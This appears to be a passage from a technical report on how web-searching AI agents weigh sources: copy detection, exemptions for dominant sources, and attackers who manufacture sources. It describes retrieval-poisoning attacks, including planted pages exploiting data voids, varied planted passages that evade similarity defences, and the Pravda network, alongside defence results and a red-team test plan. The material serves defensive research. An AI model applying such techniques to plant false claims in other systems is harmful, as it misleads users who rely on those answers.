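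The models also rarely abstained. When the researchers removed the sources and added the option "Can't be answered", the models had no reason to believe one table over the other, yet eight of the 13 gave that option a probability below 10 per cent. An agent that relies on such a model to abstain will seldom do so.

### Recognising a shared source and counting it twice

Newer models are much better at recognising when two documents share a source, but they do not always use that information. Medical research provides a good test because one clinical trial often leads to several papers. A later paper may add useful results on side effects or a subgroup, but it does not show that a second trial has found the same thing.

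In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) checked trial records by hand to find papers that reported on the same trial. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first saw the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The two candidates for new evidence were a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

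GPT-5.5 correctly identified the independent candidate in all ten attempts, and it did equally well on asthma and kidney disease. In separate conversations, it was given the first paper and a new one and asked to judge how well the evidence supported the claim. When the new paper came from the same trial, GPT-5.5 wrongly marked it as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts across the three subjects. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats.

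Krishna and colleagues then labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. On two further subjects, HIV treatment and lung cancer, this cut GPT-5.5's false confirmations from four in five to none, and the model still gave credit to separate trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake every time even with the labels. Five subjects are too few to show how common the problem is, and repeated attempts with the same papers add little. But the contrast between the two tasks is clear enough to rule out simply asking the model whether two sources are independent and assuming that its final answer will reflect its reply.

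The gap also appears outside medicine. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to check suggested answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems with those suggestions in view. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected when checking them. The result of a check therefore has to control what happens next, most reliably by having a program read the result and enforce it.

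### The instruction to count each source once

One obvious approach is to prompt the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues' puzzles, which have three reports from each of two sources, show when this helps. Suppose all six reports agree, each is right 65 per cent of the time, and the claim starts at even odds. The claim is 97.6 per cent likely to be true if the reports are independent, but 77.5 per cent likely if each source sent one report and two copies of it. A model that counts each source once will answer 77.5 per cent in both cases, which is correct only when the extra reports are copies.

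The instruction therefore replaces one possible error with another, and its value depends on which error the model was already making. The table gives the typical size of the errors (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points, for a weaker and a stronger model:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 5.5, count once | Claude Opus 5.5, count once |
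|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 (copies) | 18 | 3 | 0 |

Without the instruction, Haiku's errors came largely from giving too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. Opus, also without it, gave the right probability to within a tenth of a percentage point in all but two of 2,976 puzzles, so the instruction could only make it worse. GPT-6.1 Sol behaved the same way.

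A third pattern appeared in GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that tended to ignore the reports and repeat the starting probability. It seldom followed the instruction correctly, yet its answers to puzzles with independent reports improved, apparently because the instruction made it give the evidence some weight. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor way to find out whether the instruction helps.

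Two milder alternatives did less damage. The first was a note that a copy or rewording adds nothing but other reports from the same source may add something, so the model should avoid giving them too much or too little weight. The note almost never made any of the four commercial models noticeably worse, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did. The second alternative takes the majority of each source's reports instead of the earliest. The researchers calculated that its typical error is 14 points instead of 21 when the reports are independent, but they didn't test it on models.

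The puzzles stated the exact correlation, which gave the stronger models an advantage that an agent on the web will lack. On a real question about a fire, for example, nobody knows whether two statements from the fire service correlate at 0.3 or 0.6. In a smaller follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when they had the numbers. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on the missing numbers.

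### Confirmation before a model learns

The decision whether to accept a claim has longer-lasting effects when a model trains on what it accepts, because it cannot easily remove a false claim afterwards. Metales and colleagues simulated a small model that learned from 30 days of news. The news contained 500 true claims, half of which had only one source, and 171 lies, each with one original report and ten copies.

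Waiting for three reports was the worst rule. It accepted every lie and only a quarter of the true claims, because lies had more copies. Waiting for two chains, meaning two groups of reports that the copy detector had not linked, accepted half of the true claims and 57 per cent of the lies. As the share of true news with only one source rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the share of true claims that the two-chain rule accepted fell from 80 to 22 per cent.

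A better approach was to have a second model judge each claim using only one report from each chain. Across four judges, this lowered the acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by no more than about four points. It helped least with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already accepted claims backed by a single report.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran their detectors on them, adding the test that looks for new names and figures. The table gives the share of claims accepted:

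| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded, with invented details | Lies from two outlets that collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 sees every report | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4 sees one report per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Two chains, no judge | 50% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 99% |
| Two chains and a judge that is right 90% of the time | 44% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

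The figures for copied lies overstate the benefit, because the same detector had originally found the chains that carried them. The gain is still large for the reworded articles, which do not have this problem. Removing copies had a larger drawback for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance of true claims fell from 34 to 24 per cent, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

The last row looks best, but it uses an imaginary judge that the researchers assumed would be right nine times out of ten. The real judges were far weaker. The row still shows why a count and a judgement work better together. The count stops most copies, and the judge catches some of the lies that have two separate sources, which no count can do.

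Once a lie was accepted into the training data, repeating it made little difference. The model absorbed 86 per cent of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83 per cent when it trained on each claim once. Removing duplicates is therefore no substitute for checking claims before accepting them.

### What belongs in the pipeline and what in the prompt

The pipeline, the ordinary program code that runs around the model, should remove copies before the model reads anything, because notes about copying had no effect on small models and even GPT-5.5 failed to act on the copying it had recognised. The pipeline should also record the origins of each claim, count them, and block any action that lacks the required number, such as a payment, even if the model has concluded that the action is justified.

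Separate reports from one origin should be treated less strictly than copies, because the model can use the details that each one adds. The pipeline can keep two or three of them, within the cap, and group them under a heading that names the origin, while counting them as one source for confirmation. This avoids most of the loss that Shao and colleagues measured, and it resembles the trial labels that worked for GPT-5.5.

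Decisions that need judgement belong in the prompt. It can ask the model to split a draft into claims, check whether a passage actually states a claim, and attribute claims that have only one origin. It should always allow an answer such as "not enough independent evidence yet", so that the model does not have to choose between true and false too early. The pipeline should respond to that answer by searching again or pausing.

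Developers should test any instruction about weighing sources on the model they plan to use. Shao and colleagues suggest asking questions with known answers, both with and without the instruction, and comparing the Brier scores, the average squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Their full set of 14,400 puzzles cost between $0.43 and $80 per commercial model, so a developer can afford to repeat such a test whenever the model changes.

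## Making exceptions for sources that are rightly dominant

An agent that needs two independent origins for every claim can never state the law as fact, because everything written about a statute derives from the statute. A *dominant source* is an origin that supplies most of the good evidence on a question, such as an official register or a large reference work. Treating it like any other origin can make the agent less accurate, but exempting it from the requirement gives anyone who captures it control of the answer. How much harm the requirement does depends on why the source dominates.

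### Why some sources dominate

Some sources settle the matter they describe. A firm's registered address is whatever appears in the company register, and the wording of a statute fixes how much notice a landlord must give. Suppose a tenant asks about notice, and the agent retrieves six sections of the act and four law firms' summaries of it. A cap of two passages per site drops four sections, perhaps including the exception that applies to this tenant. A cap of two passages per original source is worse, because the law firms took their information from the act, so the agent keeps only two of the ten passages. The agent still needs to confirm that the text is genuine and up to date, which it can do by checking the official site and the list of later amendments.

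Some sources dominate because only they have the data. For example, only a streaming company knows how many subscribers it has. A cap on how much the agent takes from one source rarely matters here, since one passage is enough to give the figure. A rule requiring independent confirmation stops the agent from stating the figure as fact. That is often the right result, because the company may have a reason to exaggerate and nobody else can check. The agent can still attribute the figure to the company, so no exemption is needed.

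A source can also dominate because it is more accurate than the rest. Suppose a national weather service is right 98 per cent of the time and two amateur forecasters are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and each has one vote, the majority is right only 95 per cent of the time. *AuthorityBench* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which documents four models read before answering. Choosing by the authority of the source improved accuracy most. This is a reason to let good sources dominate when nobody has captured them.

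Finally, a large platform can dominate because many people publish on it. Ten Reddit users whose vacuum cleaners broke in the same way are ten witnesses, but a cap of two passages per site keeps only two of their reports. The platform doesn't need an exemption if the agent can count each author separately.

### What an agent loses without user-written sites

Zhang and colleagues tested the strictest possible cap, zero, by running their 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without a block on eight user-written sites.

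| Average per question | No block | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

Co-STORM did not search again to replace the missing pages, so it worked from fewer sources, but the quality score fell by less than 1 per cent. Taken at face value, this suggests that blocking these sites barely reduces quality.

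Zhang and colleagues think the score understates the loss. It came from a small language model that rated coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they argue that such ratings mainly reflect how well the agent's own model writes up whatever it finds. Their measure of how much the sources differed in meaning also fell only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585, but it does not fully capture how a first-person account differs from an official page. They add that blocking removes real community expertise and might do more harm to agents that read fewer pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieves about six per question.

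These objections are reasonable, because none of the four marks measures whether the advice was correct. A report could lose the one forum post that explains how to cancel a subscription and still score well. But the objections aren't backed by measurements. The measured drop is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that blocking degrades the reports. The team also chose topics where people value other users' advice, so a large loss should have been easier to find than in ordinary searches. Questions with known answers would be a better test.

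A cap of two pages per site would do less damage than a block. Co-STORM retrieved an average of about 1.5 Reddit pages per question, so the cap would have left many of its searches unchanged. The eight-site block also did not cover other sites that anyone can edit, or ordinary sites that an attacker has broken into.

### When balance misleads

Giving a weak source as much room as a strong one can misrepresent what experts have concluded, as newspaper coverage of climate change shows. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published by four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to it, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural changes explained all the warming. Another 35 per cent presented both views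 but emphasised the human contribution, the approach closest to what scientists had concluded.

According to earlier research cited by Boykoff and Boykoff, reporters present both sides of a scientific claim instead of checking it because they often lack the time or expertise. An agent that cannot judge which source is right might likewise use a diversity rule as a substitute for checking.

A cap can create this problem even if it ignores opinions. Suppose the cap allows one passage per origin, and an agent reads one from a report in which hundreds of scientists assess the published research and one from a blogger who rejects it. The two look equally well supported. The agent should treat the assessment as a summary of many studies, each with its own data, and count the studies behind the claim.

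The 2004 figure no longer describes newspapers, although researchers still cite it as if it did. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and examines coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers or newspaper groups across five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 90 per cent described them accurately and 150, or about 6 per cent, were falsely balanced. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the later one covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, but they suggest that false balance can become rare even on a politically contested subject. An agent should find out how far the experts agree before it reserves places for different views.

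### When one source confirms more than two

Two reports from one source can sometimes support a claim more strongly than one report from each of two sources. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, prove this with a simple model. An instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always gives the right answer. An unreliable instrument answers at random, with a probability a of saying yes. If both answers are yes, two separate instruments give more support than one instrument used twice only when

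1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

Suppose the claim starts at even odds, each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable (r), and an unreliable instrument gives a positive result 10 per cent of the time (a). Two positive results from one instrument make the claim 96 per cent likely, whereas one from each of two instruments makes it 92 per cent likely. An unreliable instrument would give two positive results only 1 per cent of the time, so the second is strong evidence that the instrument works. If each instrument has at least an even chance of being reliable, positive results from two instruments always support the claim more strongly than two from the same instrument.

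Repetition can also count against a source. Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument that is probably unreliable and, if so, nearly always gives a positive result. When it gives positive results on two different weak tests of the same claim, the second result can make the claim less likely. For similar reasons, readers distrust a review site that recommends every product it mentions.

However, an attacker's page supports the attacker's claim every time the agent consults it, rather than answering at random. In the formula, a is therefore 1, and asking two sources is always better than asking one source twice. With r still at 20 per cent, one yes makes the claim 56 per cent likely, and a second yes from the same source adds nothing. A yes from a second source raises the figure to 61 per cent, provided the attacker's control of one source doesn't make control of the other more likely.

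Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, likewise found that varied evidence is better when unreliable sources are systematically biased. But he also found that, among sources that are only partly independent, greater independence does not always give stronger confirmation. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe a milder bias, such as that of a drug trial whose sponsor wants a positive result. The bias makes a positive result more likely, but the result still depends on whether the drug works. In their model, repeating the same kind of study can again be better than varying it. Which is better depends on how informative the biased and unbiased studies are, not on the probability of bias.

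The argument is therefore a good reason to take a second reading from a source whose errors are accidental, but it gives little support for exempting a source that someone might capture from the diversity requirement. An attacker who captures a source can supply as many consistent reports as the agent asks for.

### How much risk an exemption can bear

Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how accurate the dominant source is, how accurate the alternatives are, and how likely capture is. Suppose the dominant source is right 98 per cent of the time when nobody has captured it, and the alternatives together are right 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three independent sources achieves roughly 90 per cent if each is right 80 per cent of the time. If q is the chance of capture, and capture always produces a wrong answer, an agent that relies on the dominant source is right with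 probability 0.98(1 − q), which is higher than 0.90 as long as q is below about 8 per cent.

Errors from capture may do more harm than ordinary ones, because the attacker chooses them. If each costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the expected cost of relying on the dominant source is

0.02(1 − q) + 10q

The expected cost of relying on the alternatives is 0.10, so the exemption pays only while q is below about 0.8 per cent. The table gives the highest chance of capture at which an exemption still pays:

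| Accuracy of the alternatives | Capture costs the same as an ordinary error | Capture costs 10 times as much | Capture costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 97% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Exempting a dominant source from the diversity requirement gains little when the alternatives are nearly as good, so even a small risk of capture outweighs the benefit. The exemption can be worth keeping despite a substantial risk if the alternatives are poor.

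The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot affect the alternative sources. If those sources copy from the dominant one, a false claim in it will spread to them, and avoiding the dominant source gives no protection. The chance of capture may also rise once attackers learn about the exemption, because they then need to change only one source.

The agent can reduce the risk by relying on the dominant source but comparing its answers with those of the alternatives. If the sources' errors are independent, the alternatives disagree with an uncaptured dominant source on about 12 per cent of questions and with a captured one on at least 90 per cent. The agent can investigate these disagreements instead of automatically following either side.

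### A decade of invented history

A site's chance of capture can be much higher on one subject than it is on average. In 2022 a Chinese novelist known as Yifan was looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia and read about a great silver mine at Kashin. Kashin is a real town, but the mine never existed. The site described 40,000 slaves and freedmen working there, and hundreds of related articles covered the wars that Russian princes had supposedly fought over it.

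According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, an editor who called herself Zhemao had been adding false history to Wikipedia since 2010. She created 206 articles, contributed to hundreds more, and ran at least four puppet accounts that lent one another credibility. She mixed her inventions with real people and events. She claimed on her profile to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history, but later said she was a housewife who had left education after high school.

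An agent with a blanket exemption for Wikipedia could have filled all ten of its places with her articles and found that they agreed. A cap of two passages per site would have let in fewer. But the agent would still have needed independent confirmation because, as with the invented restaurant, no honest source had a reason to contradict them.

Zhemao's articles were a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia. The chance that a randomly chosen question would lead to one was probably far below the 0.8 per cent threshold, but a question about the silver mine of Kashin was almost certain to do so. A developer who exempts the whole site because it is accurate on average trusts obscure articles as much as those that thousands of people check.

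*TriShieldRAG* shows how an exemption for trusted sources can become absolute. Its second stage gives each document a trust score from 0 to 1, with up to 0.45 for where the document came from, 0.35 for agreement with other documents and 0.20 for relevance. It drops any document that scores below 0.35. A document from a trusted source scores at least 0.45, so this stage keeps it even if it is irrelevant and contradicts every other document. The paper presents this as a guarantee for correctly labelled documents, but the stage would also keep a false article from a trusted site.

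### Narrower exceptions

Several designs let an agent use a dominant source without trusting everything in it. They protect against different kinds of capture, so a developer may need more than one.

An agent can split a platform such as Reddit by author or thread, treating each commenter as a separate origin while still capping the number of comments from one discussion. To do this, it must break pages into their parts. The three research agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked did not, so everything on a page they retrieved could enter their pipelines. If an agent recommended only restaurants that two commenters had named, a single planted comment would no longer be enough to get a restaurant recommended.

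Someone with a second account could get around that rule, and Zhemao had at least four accounts, so the agent should also look for confirmation outside the platform. Communities on the same platform also differ. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found members moderated much more in Reddit's more institutionalised communities, while other communities consistently upvoted unreliable content. An exemption for one well-run community is therefore easier to defend than one for all of Reddit.

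Encyclopedias and scientific assessments mostly report what other people found, so the agent can open the documents they cite and count the origins of those documents instead. This would have caught Stoner, whose Wikipedia paragraph cited his own website. The agent also has to check that the cited document supports the claim. Yifan found that a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century.

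He also noticed that the Russian versions of the articles were shorter or missing. This was a warning sign, because Russian editors should have known more about the subject. Agreement between language editions is weaker evidence because editors translate articles, and one of Zhemao's had appeared in English, Arabic and Russian. Following citations takes extra page requests, and many sources are in books or behind paywalls. When the agent cannot open a source, it should treat the claim as unconfirmed rather than assume the footnote supports it.

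A retrieval system can discount less reliable sources instead of dropping them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48 to 72 per cent. The test assumed that document labels would identify the unreliable sources, but the open web has no such labels.

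*MIRAGE* (2026) gives more weight to agreement than to reputation. It scores a claim by taking the natural logarithm of one plus the number of independent supporters, then adding half of a trust value that runs from 0.2 to 0.9. A further term for search rank is meant only to break ties. Leaving that term out, and assuming that all of a claim's supporters are equally trusted, the scores are:

| Independent supporters | Lowest trust | Highest trust |
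|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.84 |

The designers intended two sources with the lowest trust to outweigh one with the highest, and they narrowly do. Two highly trusted sources still outweigh three with little trust, so reputation can count for more than an extra source. Even this weighting would be wrong for a company register, because two forum posts could outweigh the register on a company's registered address.

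Bayes' rule gives accurate sources more influence. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 98 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 49, about as much as six independent sources that are each right 65 per cent of the time. If the more accurate source has a 5 per cent chance of capture, and capture always produces the wrong answer, it multiplies the odds by only 13.5, about as much as four of the less accurate sources. A developer could use a discount like this to set the ranking in ReliabilityRAG, which favours higher-ranked documents when it chooses between consistent sets.

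**Using older, stable versions.** Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so an agent could read only text that has survived for, say, 30 days. This gives editors time to remove false additions, but the agent would miss recent news. The delay works best on busy pages, because a text's age is good evidence only when people have been reading and correcting the page. If editors remove half of the remaining false edits to an article every week, only about 5 per cent last 30 days. If removing half takes five years, about 99 per cent last that long. Zhemao's inventions would have passed easily, because some were more than ten years old.

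Yang and colleagues designed their quota only for questions with no single accepted answer. A developer could extend this approach by making exceptions for other types of question, sending questions about the law to the official legislation site and questions about registered addresses to the company register. Neither site would be exempt on other subjects. The question comes from the user, so an attacker cannot change its type by editing a web page.

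A person should list the exempt sites by exact address in advance. If the agent decided which sites looked official, Stoner's $12 domain might have qualified. The list will always have gaps. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a service can rely on sources it has selected, but that those sources cannot cover every question. The ordinary rule should still apply to questions the listed sites don't cover.

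If an answer rests on one source, the agent can tell the user: "The company register gives this address. I did not look for confirmation elsewhere." For the Kashin mine, it could have warned that every description came from Chinese Wikipedia and that it had found no separate historical record. Even with a warning, actions that the agent cannot undo need confirmation through a separate channel, however good the source usually is.

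## Testing the rule against an attacker who manufactures sources

The most serious objection to source diversity requirements is that any rule that counts origins gives attackers a reason to create more of them. An attacker who can pass as ten origins gets ten times the influence the rule allows a single origin. In the news simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that waited for two separate groups of reports accepted 99 per cent of the lies that two colluding outlets published.

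### Why one party can pass as many

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) described the problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system might keep a file on five computers so that losing one does no harm. If one person secretly runs all five, that protection disappears.

A computer in such a network sees only the identities that other computers present, not who runs those computers. It has three ways to check that two identities belong to different parties: asking a trusted authority, testing the identities itself, or relying on recommendations from identities it has already accepted. Douceur proves that the second and third ways fail under realistic conditions.

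A test has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass, so an attacker with ten times that participant's resources can pass as ten identities. Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve a puzzle for one identity after another, without limit.

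Recommendations from accepted identities do not help much. If a newcomer needs three of them, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use those to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that without an authority, a system is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone checks everyone else at the same time, and more identities must vouch for a newcomer than there are attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system.

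These assumptions are even less realistic on the web. An agent cannot ask a newspaper to solve a puzzle before quoting it, and a state broadcaster has far more than ten times the resources of a student blogger. One person can build websites one after another on the same laptop. Links and citations work like recommendations, which an attacker's sites can give one another, as Zhemao's puppet accounts did on Chinese Wikipedia. Domain registries ensure that no two sites share an address, but they let one person hold as many addresses as they will pay for.

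### What the rule adds to the price

Douceur's argument shows that counting identities cannot by itself limit an attacker's influence. The rule can still make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to use more sites. If an agent reads ten passages and follows the majority, one site that supplies six of them decides the answer when there is no cap. With a cap of two passages per site, the attacker needs three sites, and with a cap of one, the attacker needs six.

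Those caps multiply the price of an identity, so they give very little protection when identities are almost free. Stoner paid $12 for his domain, and at that price the caps raise the price of an attack to $36 or $72, which would deter nobody. If an attacker needed a working newsroom that cost $20,000 to pass as each separate origin, the price would rise from $20,000 to $60,000 or $120,000.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give some idea of what an attack requires on the live web. They invented 56 claims that no existing page addressed, including one that small aircraft are always red, and published a single page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer used the page's content, cited the page or listed it as a source.

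| Where the page appeared | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new address, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new address, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new addresses were on GitHub Pages, which hosts sites for free, so the attempts in the second row required little more than submitting a page to Google. Overall, 29 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 56 per cent on the old domain. The gap cannot be attributed to age alone, because the old domain also had links from other sites and each row tested different claims. About a quarter of the answers that used or cited a planted page included some kind of warning.

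An agent that required two origins would not have asserted any of these claims, because only one page supported each. But suppose the attacker publishes several pages about a claim at separate free addresses, the agent fails to connect them, and each page has a 29 per cent chance of reaching the answer. With two pages, both reach it about 8 per cent of the time. With four, at least two reach it 33 per cent of the time, so the attacker succeeds slightly more often than with a single page and no rule.

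Guerra and colleagues did not test several pages on one claim, and this calculation assumes the pages succeed or fail independently. They probably would not, since some claims were much easier to plant than others. On an easy claim, even two or three pages might be enough.

### Passages written to look unrelated

An attacker with several identities still has to stop the agent from noticing what their texts have in common. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen and colleagues tested how well varied writing does this. For each question, they planted five passages that supported the same false answer in different styles and with different reasoning. One of the five also cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. For comparison, they ran an older attack whose five passages were more alike.

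The systems retrieved five passages per question from a large Wikipedia collection, and three small open models answered. The attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's claim and left out the correct one. These are the averages for the three models on HotpotQA, when the attacker had no access to the search model:

| Defence | Success with similar passages | Success with varied passages |
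|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG look for clusters of suspiciously similar passages, and varying the writing broke up those clusters. When the attacker could also use the search model's internals to tune the passages, the attack's success rate rose to 36 per cent against TrustRAG and 38 per cent against SeCon-RAG. Both defences still stopped most attacks, so looking for similar passages is worth doing. But a developer who had tested only the older attack would have thought these defences almost perfect.

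RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which rely on votes and on consistency between answers, were already weak against the older attack because the systems retrieved so many planted passages. In a separate run with the same search model, 492 of the 500 planted passages for HotpotQA (98.4 per cent) reached the model, filling an average of 4.9 out of five places. On at least 92 of the 100 questions, the model therefore received only planted passages.

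If an attacker plants all five passages, no vote can recover the true answer. Suppose they all blame a fire on arson. A rule that treats every passage alike must handle them as it would five honest passages that agreed, so if it rejected arson here, it would also reject it when arson was the true cause. The largest consistent set in ReliabilityRAG would also be the attacker's. To do better, the system needs information from outside the five passages, such as who wrote them, the model's prior knowledge, or the next search results.

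The same defences do much better when planted passages are a minority. Tan and colleagues planted a fifth of the passages in their HotpotQA tests, and keyword counting held the attack success rate to 24 per cent with Mistral-7B. The rate was 72 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test with a model from the same family, where planted passages were the majority, though the two tests used different attacks. Switching to a search model called DPR also helped. Planted passages then filled only about 2.6 of the five places, and average attack success against RobustRAG fell from 69 to 54 per cent.

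The planted passages had no publishers, so the experiment does not directly test a cap on passages per origin. A cap of one would remove four of the five planted passages only if the agent could tell that one party wrote them all. The agent could instead read more passages, though the attacker can respond by planting more. The agent needs six correct passages to outvote five planted ones, so it would have to read at least 11 in total, or 14 if only two-thirds of the honest ones answer the question.

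The test favoured the attacker, who knew each question in advance and could add text directly to the collection without having to rank in a public search engine. It used only 100 questions from each of two datasets, and its models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might reject more of the false answers from memory, but that would not help with questions about obscure or recent events.

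### State-backed falsehoods in deployed systems

The Pravda network is the best-documented large-scale attempt to manufacture sources. *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, describes the sites over which the network spreads its republished material as "seemingly independent websites". The American Sunlight Project, which tracks disinformation, has identified more than 180 suspected sites. It estimates that 97 core domains and subdomains publish over 10,000 articles a day, according to the German broadcaster DW. Some of the sites have only about 1,000 visitors a month, so people are probably not their main audience.

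The network's growth fits Douceur's description of one party creating identities as needed. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* dates the first article on each site and finds that new domains appeared in coordinated waves, including one in April 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. Wikipedia contributors have also unintentionally vouched for the sites by citing Pravda pages for material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). An agent that followed those citations to find the original source would stop at the Pravda page, one step before the sanctioned outlet.

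Counting origins instead of domains would reduce most of the network to a few sources, if the agent could recognise the copying or had a list of the sites. Such a list is practical for a network this famous, but it would not protect against an undiscovered one.

It is less clear how often the network's claims reach users. NewsGuard's figure of a third, from early 2025, omits important results. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the full breakdown: chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 per cent of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 per cent, and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent. In the audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, and only four of them used the sites to support a false claim. The others still tended to lend the sites some respectability. About a third of them presented the sites as one side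 of "conflicting reports", and only one told the user that the site was a source of disinformation.

A newer test gives better results. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published an experiment, which Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. NPR put 30 questions written by NewsGuard researchers to six chatbots and four search engines. Each question rested on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

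| | Responses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | Debunked about three-quarters, failed to challenge 12 (7%) |
| First page of search results | 120 | Failed 18 times (15%) |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | Debunked a majority, but failed more often than ordinary links |

All six chatbots caught the false premise about the monastery. The comparison with search engines is loose, because a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The AI summaries varied a lot by company. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses NPR marked as failures still gave useful context.

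An attacker can impersonate a trusted outlet, which is easier than building a new identity. In one error from the test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. An agent should therefore credit a claim to an outlet only after finding it on the outlet's own site or verified account.

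Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. In a January test built on ten claims, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time. Euronews (2026) reported that researchers at the think tank Demos, using 50 propaganda narratives, found mainstream models, including Gemini, citing an outlet under EU sanctions. These tests used different claims, prompts and scoring, so the gap between 28 and 7 per cent is weak evidence of whether chatbots are improving.

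Coverage by an honest source seems to matter. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93 per cent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference.

None of these tests varied the number of sites behind a claim, so they cannot show whether 180 sites mislead a chatbot more often than one site would, or whether a diversity rule would have changed the outcome.

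### A test that finds the breaking point

A developer can answer those questions offline, with invented claims and a saved copy of the search results:

1. Collect about 200 questions with known answers. Include questions with many honest sources, questions with only one, questions that ask for a list, and questions about things that do not exist.
2. Save the search results for each question, so that every version of the rule works from the same pages and no false claim reaches the live web.
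3. Measure the agent's performance with no planted text, both with and without the rule.
4. Add passages from one captured origin, then two, and so on up to six or more.
5. Spread each origin's passages over one, two or five apparent outlets.
6. Write the passages first as exact copies, then as edited copies, and finally as complete rewrites.
7. Repeat each run several times and record when attack success passes a limit chosen in advance, such as 10 per cent.
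8. Do it all again with an attacker who knows the rule.

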